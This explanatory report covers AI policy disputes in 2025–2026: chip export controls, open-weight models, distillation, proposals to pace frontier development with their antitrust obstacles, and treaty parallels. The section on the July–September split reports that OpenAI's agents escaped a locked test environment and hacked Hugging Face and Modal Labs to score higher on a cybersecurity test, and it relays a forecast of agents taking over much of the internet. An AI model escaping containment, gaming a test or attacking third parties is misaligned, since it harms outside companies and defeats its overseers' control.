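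Huang told the committee in his written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. Banks accused him of now favouring an idea that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat. Nvidia spent about that much on all federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks was probably overstating its spending on this bill. The change in Huang's position is still striking, but supporting a general principle doesn't oblige Nvidia to do anything, whereas the bill would have made the company prove that it had no American backlog.

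Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to add the three chip measures to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress had not voted on the final text by 5 December, and the bill would still need Trump's signature.

Companies had won some concessions by then. Negotiators had shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. They had also dropped a ban on servicing restricted chip-making equipment in China and required American permission instead, which helps the Dutch manufacturer ASML. Nvidia announced that specialist AI clouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The company may have hoped to show that a tracking law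 was unnecessary, or accepted that one was coming.

Nvidia also had less to lose from a ban than before. It had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, and its sales of less advanced chips there were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, compared with 17% at the time of the Diffusion rule. A ban would still rule out the much larger sales it might make if relations with China improved.

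### The letter on open-weight models

The dispute over open models became public in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, and Chinese open-weight models were winning customers because they were cheap and good enough for many businesses. The Peak, a business newsletter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls on open models, which they considered too powerful to distribute freely. The heads of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet defended open models.

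On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to promote an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes this request and the companies' argument that a strong open ecosystem matters more to American leadership than any single frontier model.

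TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI later signed the letter too, which makes it hard to divide developers simply into closed and open camps. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or The Peak may have overstated what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI may also have wanted limits on Chinese models or on the most dangerous ones, since a company can oppose "premature" restrictions while supporting others. In 2025, OpenAI had told the White House that the choice between open and closed models was a false one.

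Anthropic's position is better documented, but narrower than a general opposition to open models. In 2025 it asked for export controls on certain model weights, and in May 2026 it called for better protection against the theft of American AI technology. Neither measure would necessarily stop an American developer from publishing a model that officials considered safe.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model, called the teacher, and collects its answers. It then adjusts the parameters of its own model, the student, to make the following sum as large as possible:

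Σ log q(answer | question)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over all collected pairs. Training makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on questions nobody asked the teacher.

Distillation requires access to the teacher's answers, but not its weights. If a closed developer charges $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and enough computing power to train it, but it can avoid much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. Developers also use distillation on their own models, for example to make small versions that are cheaper to run.

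OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by distilling American models, and that this is theft of intellectual property. TechRadar reported that the White House also accused China of stealing from Anthropic. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed out that the companies complaining built their products with large amounts of other people's books, music and video. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not answer the security argument, because a copied capability can be dangerous whether or not the original developer had a right to its training data.

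Distillation matters to the commercial dispute because it reduces closed developers' return on research. In the example at the start of this section, the closed developer needs its $600 to pay for the next model. If a competitor can copy much of that model for far less and publish the result, any company with chips can host it for the cost of computing. Nvidia and the cloud providers then earn money from an ability that OpenAI or Anthropic paid to develop.

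Distillation also affects the argument over chip controls. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios. If distillation explains much of that progress, Chinese developers need fewer chips to keep up than the controls' supporters assume. But training and running a distilled model still takes chips, so limits on computing would remain useful alongside measures against distillation. If Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to their own research, measures against distillation would achieve much less. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much each factor contributed.

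Limits on American open-weight models would do little to stop distillation from closed ones, because a Chinese developer could still buy answers from Claude or ChatGPT through intermediaries. Better customer checks, detection of suspicious use and penalties for copying address the problem more directly. The theft complaint is therefore a weak reason to stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing models, though it may be a reason to restrict the use of a Chinese model shown to be a copy.

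### Public arguments and commercial interests

The security case against publication is strongest for models with dangerous abilities, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers to examine and improve AI, including its safety. Publishing an ordinary language model may help defenders more than attackers, but the reverse could be true of one that can help to build a biological weapon. Limits based on tested abilities would fit this evidence better than a rule for all open models. Even those limits would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic commercially if they applied to the strongest free competitors.

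Huang promotes open models as a way to help start-ups and universities innovate, but these models also create customers for Nvidia's chips and for Hugging Face, the platform Nvidia has agreed to buy. Closed developers can reply that fewer companies will fund the next advance if competitors copy every one. The same argument is made for patents, and it is weaker where developers publish their models voluntarily.

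The signatories are right that open-weight models increase competition among developers, since a free model limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. But these models leave Nvidia's dominance of the chip market largely intact. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports the letter's related argument that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems. This would probably happen if the United States restricted only its own publishers, but a rule that also covered imported models would have a different effect.

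The table compares the companies' positions in the two disputes. Firms marked "unclear" may have taken a position that press reports do not mention.

| Company | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Open models, 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed | Led the letter | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft | Publicly in favour | Signed | Buys chips, hosts models and owns part of OpenAI |
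| Amazon | Reportedly in favour, in private | Unclear | Buys chips, hosts models and owns part of Anthropic |
| Meta | No position | Signed | Buys chips and has published open models |
| Alphabet | No position | Did not sign at first, but its chief executive defended open models | Designs chips, rents out computing, sells Gemini and owns part of Anthropic |
| IBM | Unclear | Signed | Sells software and services to businesses |
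| OpenAI | Unclear | Reportedly sought tighter controls, later signed | Sells access to closed models |
| Anthropic | In favour | Did not sign at first, reportedly sought tighter controls | Sells access to closed models |

Microsoft's position in both disputes fits its business of buying chips and renting out computing. It wanted more chips for itself, or easier permission to install them abroad, and many models for customers to run on them. It signed the letter while OpenAI was still absent, despite its stake in OpenAI.

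### Why Nvidia won in 2025 and struggled in 2026

Nvidia, which opposed the GAIN AI Act, cared more about the outcome than Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the bill. Both companies could prosper without it, and they depended on Nvidia for processors. Neither had much reason to risk its goodwill with the White House, and Amazon reportedly gave its support only in private. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) described how Republicans who worried about China were also reluctant to confront Trump. Nvidia and the administration had to win only the final negotiation, where leaving out a disputed provision was easier than defending it.

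In 2026 Nvidia still had a stake in exports and Huang still had access to Trump, but other conditions had changed. Senators of both parties now had evidence of smuggling, and a televised hearing made the issue much more visible. This fits Smith's finding that companies lose influence when the public pays attention. White House officials also gave Congress technical help with the chip measures instead of campaigning against them as they had against the GAIN AI Act. Trump's loyalty to Huang would have helped Nvidia little if it did not extend to the company's position on legislation.

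The bills also differed. The ban on Blackwell sales would mainly write an existing restriction into law, whereas the GAIN AI Act threatened sales the administration wanted to allow. Trump could accept the ban without giving up any sales he had approved, though the 30-day review would reduce his control over later ones. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the change was due to the scandal, the bills' contents or the Republicans' defeat in the November elections.

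Anthropic's role is also uncertain. It supported stricter controls in both years but lost in the first, and it spent far less on lobbying than Amazon or Microsoft. Lawmakers who saw chips as a military issue had reasons to act without Anthropic's support. Anthropic may have made their case easier to argue by showing that a leading American AI company did not share Nvidia's view.

A company in Nvidia's position seems most likely to get its way when the president wants the same outcome and its opponents have other priorities. It is more vulnerable when legislators have their own reasons to act, especially reasons that have little to do with the industry's profits. Lobbying by other companies then matters less, because those companies can offer lawmakers little reason to drop a national security concern.

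Nvidia has a stronger position on open models. Most large companies are on its side, OpenAI signed its letter, and it only has to prevent new restrictions. Anthropic could hardly defeat this group alone. It might gain more powerful allies on distillation, because lawmakers who want to keep American chips from China may also want to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. Nvidia would find it harder to block a law limited to Chinese models copied from American ones than a general limit on open weights, since American publishers such as Meta would have little reason to help it oppose the narrower law.

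## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier development

The disputes over chips and open models were about who may have advanced AI. In the second half of 2026, AI companies also argued publicly about how fast they should improve it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the same side this time, but American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

### From the July letter to the September split

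On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

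A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that senior executives were among the signatories and that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Someone who thought the current pace was fine could therefore sign. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

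In September Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

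Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call to slow down. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown, and President Trump resisted it.

AI-linked shares fell during the dispute. Investors may have expected slower development to reduce orders for chips and data centres, but they had also just heard about models hacking other companies.

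### What the two sides argued

Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two developments changed his mind about slowing down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. The Hugging Face breach then showed that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that spending even an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

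The breach is well documented, but Amodei's forecast of what a stronger group of agents could do is his personal judgment. His argument also depends on how companies use the extra time, since a developer that trains more slowly but moves its staff to new products gains little safety.

Altman presented pacing as worthwhile despite its drawbacks. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have "significant costs". He added that competitive pressure on American companies did not justify recklessness.

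Huang said publicly that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict" and that companies earn trust through safety. If so, a company that wants customers already has a reason to build safe products and needs no agreement with its rivals. That incentive is strongest when unsafe products harm the customers themselves. The Hugging Face breach harmed companies that had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, so customers' trust gives a developer only part of the incentive it needs.

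Zuckerberg also said each company should ensure safety for itself. He said in September that the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as its makers intend. The Trump administration was mainly concerned that the United States would lose its lead over China. Amodei replied that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice that lead, but whether this is true depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

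Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a different objection, that a few powerful companies from one country would set both the safety standards and the maximum pace of development for everyone else. Cohere competes with those companies, but a customer or a foreign government could make the same complaint.

Commercial interest explains Huang's position fairly well, but not the split between Musk and Zuckerberg. Meta and Musk's xAI both trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026, and a trailing company might welcome a slowdown as a chance to catch up or fear that it would keep the company behind. Musk and Meta had already disagreed over SB 1047 in 2024.

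### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Axios compares the developers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose two equal developers would each save $5 billion a year by slowing down, but a developer that slows down alone loses $8 billion of profit to its rival. The table shows the change in one developer's yearly profit, in billions of dollars.

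| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its pace | 0 | +8 |
| Developer slows down | −3 | +5 |

In both columns, the developer earns more by keeping its pace, and so does its rival, so neither slows down. If they could make a binding agreement to slow down, each would gain $5 billion. But their customers would wait longer for better models, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from profiting this way. A slowdown that companies want purely for safety could look the same on paper as one they want for profit.

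The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning they do not consider any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the gains. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies that want to test models together, but would not stop private lawsuits.

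Even the rule of reason may not protect an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for safety. A developer could try to distinguish its case, for instance by showing that the agreement improved the product, but its central argument would be very close to the one the Court rejected.

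Joint lobbying has much stronger protection under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s. In the first, American railways had campaigned together against lorries and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek a law together, even if they hope it will hurt their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may therefore jointly ask Congress to make every developer wait 90 days between models, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree among themselves to wait.

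The protection covers asking for a law, but not everything companies might do to get one. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid higher fees. The lawyers wanted new legislation, but the boycott they used to get it was illegal. Developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law might have the same problem.

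This asymmetry favours opponents of pacing, such as Nvidia and Meta, because they get what they want if nothing happens. Companies on either side can campaign together, but supporters need a law or an exemption before they can safely carry out their proposal. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

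AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a new antitrust suit accused the four companies, including Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since companies may reach the same decision separately. Public support for Amodei's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict what OpenAI sells.

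Separate decisions to slow down can closely resemble an agreement. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Rivals don't have to reply to such a statement, but one that slows down in response does almost what an agreement would require. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also discourage joint safety tests and information sharing, even where the benefits are clear.

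### The exemption in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed a partial remedy in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A House version of 23 July has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, 2026). The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) gives distillation by Chinese developers as a main reason for the bill. An American developer that discovers such copying may hesitate to plan a response with its competitors. Federal law already protects companies that share information about ordinary cyber threats.

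The bill would create an affirmative defence. A plaintiff could still sue, but the companies would win if they proved that they had worked together in good faith and only to address a security risk that the bill covers. According to PRIA's summary, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing and could then share information and coordinate "limited delays or restrictions". A court could stop any conduct that harmed competition or made the security risks worse.

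These terms might let two developers hold back models with the same dangerous flaw until they fixed it. They fit a general speed limit much less well, because it would apply to models that nobody had yet found dangerous. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Schnabel and Sunny Gandhi of Encode both endorsed it in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), in which Gandhi argued that legal protection would remove companies' excuse for staying silent about threats.

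Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration accused the companies of using safety to keep competitors out.

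Huang also objected to an antitrust exemption. The companies coordinating would be Nvidia's customers, and if they agreed to train fewer or smaller models, they would in effect be agreeing to buy fewer chips. That gives Nvidia a commercial reason to object, but antitrust law has also long treated agreements among buyers with suspicion. Gomez argued that a "small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology.

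An exemption could answer part of this complaint if it required companies to publish their agreements, let smaller developers take part and expired after a year or two. The companies would still choose the speed limit themselves, which they would not do under a law. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before improving safety. This is true of monitoring and outside evaluation, which a company can start alone, but a company acting alone cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma over speed.

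### The White House Accord

On 29 September leaders from both sides of the dispute signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement from Trump's meeting with technology executives. ("Super intelligence" was Trump's new official name for AI in general.) Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed, along with Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

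- Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

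The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. Regular meetings among competitors could also create some antitrust risk, since informal approval from the executive branch does not make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful.

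Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it "a start", according to Basu, but he wanted it to lead to limits on speed. David Sacks, by contrast, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord is open to all of these readings because it refers to future laws without saying what they should contain.

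The Accord suggests a minimal position that both sides could accept: each developer should test its models, pay an outsider to check its work and report to its board. It does not commit anyone to a slower pace, a government power to block models or public audit reports. An outside auditor need only visit occasionally, whereas Amodei's essay proposed evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops.

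The companies gave up little by agreeing to these measures. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of them. OpenAI had controls to isolate models from the internet before the Hugging Face breach, and its model got around them. Most of the testing would fall to Nvidia's customers rather than to Nvidia itself. Refusing to sign in front of the president might have hurt any of the companies more than signing did.

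A law containing the same four duties would better test how much the companies agree. Meta might accept yearly audits in principle but oppose giving a government agency access to the results, and Anthropic might oppose a weak law that overrode stronger state laws. The Accord avoided both disputes by leaving out the government's role.

### Amodei's November proposals

In November Amodei tried to turn the call for pacing into an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles:

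1. Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement.
5. The government would have a role in pacing the frontier, including a power to block risky training.

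The essay still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Its most specific limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait is meant to interrupt the feedback loop so that people have time to check a model before it influences its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each generation of models and can do no work on the next generation during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50% to 75%. The real effects would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working. Even so, Anthropic was asking the government to impose a much larger slowdown on the whole industry than it would accept alone.

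That gap is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, since a law would make Anthropic's competitors wait too. It would also be expected if Anthropic wanted credit for supporting a strict rule that may never pass. It would be useful to see whether Anthropic lengthens its own wait when its lead over competitors grows, since waiting would then carry less risk.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. He also argues that good practices spread without a law, because companies compete for staff who care about them. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. This might well lead other companies to adopt embedded evaluators, which are visible and fairly cheap, but it is less likely to lead them to adopt a 90-day wait, because they would give up more than they gained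 in recruitment.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The charge is partly convincing for audits and embedded evaluators, because of their fixed costs, but less so for the speed limit. Requiring a wait before a much stronger model can work on its successor would most hinder the companies that rely most on AI for their research, including Anthropic. It would barely affect start-ups that build products on existing models.

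Other critics wanted more. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in September that outside auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies fixed their commitments and made them public. Anthropic's wait has the same weakness while it is voluntary, because the company can shorten it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a campaign called Team Human wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary cooperation between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic". She suggested making companies more responsible for the risks they create and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water, which governments can do without the companies' agreement.

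### What the executives' support was worth

Several executives said in September that AI should advance more slowly. The table compares their statements with what their companies did about binding law and what they gave up. "Unclear" means a company may have acted without announcing it.

| Company | Its leader on a slowdown | Record on binding rules | Cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In favour | Supported state safety laws and a federal power to block dangerous models | 14-day wait, embedded evaluators |
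| OpenAI | In favour | Endorsed the Illinois audit law and proposed a federal framework | Paused training after the breach, delayed its share sale |
| Google | In favour (Hassabis) | Proposed a standards body to verify developers' security practices | Unclear |
| xAI | In favour | Musk endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta | Against | Opposed SB 1047 and sought federal preemption | The Accord's audits |
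| Nvidia | Against | Opposed chip controls, position on testing laws unclear | Little |

Most of the support for binding rules came before September. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Later that month Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The September statements therefore continued a shift that had begun as states passed safety laws.

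The clearest change in lobbying after the letter was the request for an antitrust exemption. The request is consistent with sincere support for pacing, because the companies could not coordinate without risking antitrust liability. But an exemption only allows companies to slow down, while a law can require it. Amodei's November proposals were stronger than Anthropic's leaked bill, but still only an outline.

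OpenAI has the strongest claim to have made a sacrifice, because a training pause delays its products whether or not anyone else pauses. However, the pause followed a breach at OpenAI, so it is evidence of caution after an accident more than of support for a slower industry. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the delay much easier to afford. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November.

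By early December, the supporters had made pacing respectable and given it a fairly detailed plan, and two of them had made some sacrifice for it. None had shown that it would slow down substantially while its competitors kept going, and the prisoner's dilemma suggests that none will. Their support would matter much more if they used their lobbyists to back a specific bill that limits the speed of development. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine allows them to lobby for one together without an antitrust exemption.

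## How divided industries affected the ozone, climate and chemical weapons treaties

A law that slowed every American AI developer would not bind developers in other countries. Governments faced the same problem with ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases and chemical weapons, and tried to solve it by treaty. Companies disagreed about all three treaties. The United States joined the treaties on ozone and chemical weapons but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate.

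### Falkner's business conflict model

The political scientist Robert Falkner developed a theory of such disagreements in a 2008 book and summarised it in a later chapter, *Business and Global Climate Governance* (Falkner 2009). He argues that companies have an advantage over other interest groups because governments need their cooperation. Companies decide where to invest and which technologies to develop. But an environmental rule rarely affects all companies equally, and governments and campaigners can find allies among those that expect to lose less than others, or even to gain. The remaining opponents also find it harder to claim that the rule is technically impossible.

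Falkner expects firms that sell in many countries to be more open to international rules than firms that sell only at home. Within an industry, he expects technological leaders to accept strict standards more easily than laggards do. Companies at different points in a supply chain may also disagree. European supermarkets, for example, stopped selling genetically modified food against the wishes of biotechnology firms and North American exporters.

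A split in an industry does not guarantee regulation. A company has to notice that a rule would hurt its competitors more and then act on that knowledge. Even then, the firms that favour the rule may be too weak or inexperienced to win. Companies that support a treaty also influence its terms, because negotiators rely on them to know what is feasible. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". The model is hard to disprove because it fits both splits that lead to a treaty and splits that do not. It is more useful for explaining how companies affected a particular agreement than for predicting whether there will be one.

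### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American firm DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the firm's decisions over the next two decades, partly from information supplied by DuPont officials. DuPont resisted regulation at first. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend its limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise producers and users into a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan.

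British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1986 EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFC production. That summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September the company announced its support for international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits DuPont with destroying the industry's united front on its own. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont acted more carefully, winning over the Alliance and letting it announce the new position first. DuPont therefore kept its American allies, while European producers remained suspicious.

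Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production over about ten years. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. This time it acted alone, and its announcement alarmed users who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs.

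DuPont later told Congress that it had acted on the scientific consensus. The timing of its 1988 decision supports this, but the evidence was much less settled when the company first changed sides. Even after changing sides, DuPont denied that the science pointed to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a statement quoted in Greenpeace's critique *Du Pont*. Other producers and most users saw the panel's findings in 1988 but did not immediately call for a phase-out. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could follow the science at little risk to its main business.

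The threat of rules that applied only in the United States explains the 1986 decision better. DuPont and other American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of American limits on aerosols in the 1970s, while European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays. By 1986 one of DuPont's managers and the Alliance's director believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it. A treaty would also bind European competitors, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on American officials ensuring that its terms gave them no advantage.

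DuPont also had an interest in selling substitutes for CFCs. It had spent about $70 million on research into them in the late 1970s and had identified several candidates, but it expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Customers would not buy them while the cheaper CFCs were legal, so only governments could create a market for them. Without the prospect of that market, DuPont would probably still have preferred a treaty to American rules alone, but it would have had a strong incentive to make the treaty as weak as possible.

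Limits on production could also make the old product more profitable for a while, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* explains. Suppose a producer makes 100 tonnes of CFCs for $900 a tonne and sells them for $1,000 a tonne, for a profit of $10,000. If a treaty halves everyone's output and the price rises to $1,200, the producer earns $300 on each of 50 tonnes, or $15,000. Competitors would break antitrust law if they agreed privately to cut output like this, but a treaty requires them to.

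The move to substitutes favoured the largest companies. Each new chemical required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which small producers could not afford, especially those in developing countries. The large companies planned to specialise in different chemicals to limit competition between them.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped because its customers had alternatives. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than DuPont's substitutes. Electronics firms, which had insisted they needed a CFC solvent, found other ways to clean circuit boards or stopped needing to clean them. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs.

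The company did better with refrigeration, where its customers waited for it to supply a replacement for CFCs. Among the first replacements were HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. In 1990 governments agreed only to a voluntary end to HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1992 they moved the date to 2020, but the American delegation won an exception until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings. Greenpeace had meanwhile helped an East German manufacturer develop a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. HCFCs were therefore less necessary than their producers claimed, at least in small refrigerators.

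Some users wanted CFCs for longer than DuPont wanted to make them. The company planned to stop production in 1994, but American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars needed CFCs for their air conditioning. The US government, which had been working to speed up the phase-out, had to ask DuPont to continue for another year.

Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that companies may move from opposing to supporting regulation over several rounds of policymaking. DuPont's history fits this argument well. The aerosol limits had cut its profits and led it to research substitutes, so it had less reason to oppose regulation in 1986 than in 1974.

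### The Global Climate Coalition

Other industries also learned from the Montreal Protocol what to expect. In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), with 16 member organisations, to prevent compulsory cuts in carbon emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the GCC's history from tax records, testimony, press reports, archives and interviews. Membership peaked at 79 in June 1991. On average, electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of members, and oil and gas firms only about 15%.

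For a decade the GCC made much the same arguments to Congress and international negotiators: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would be expensive, and developing countries had to accept limits too. In December 1995 its own scientists told it in an internal memorandum that almost all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. The GCC continued to call the science uncertain and took part in public attacks on a leading climate scientist.

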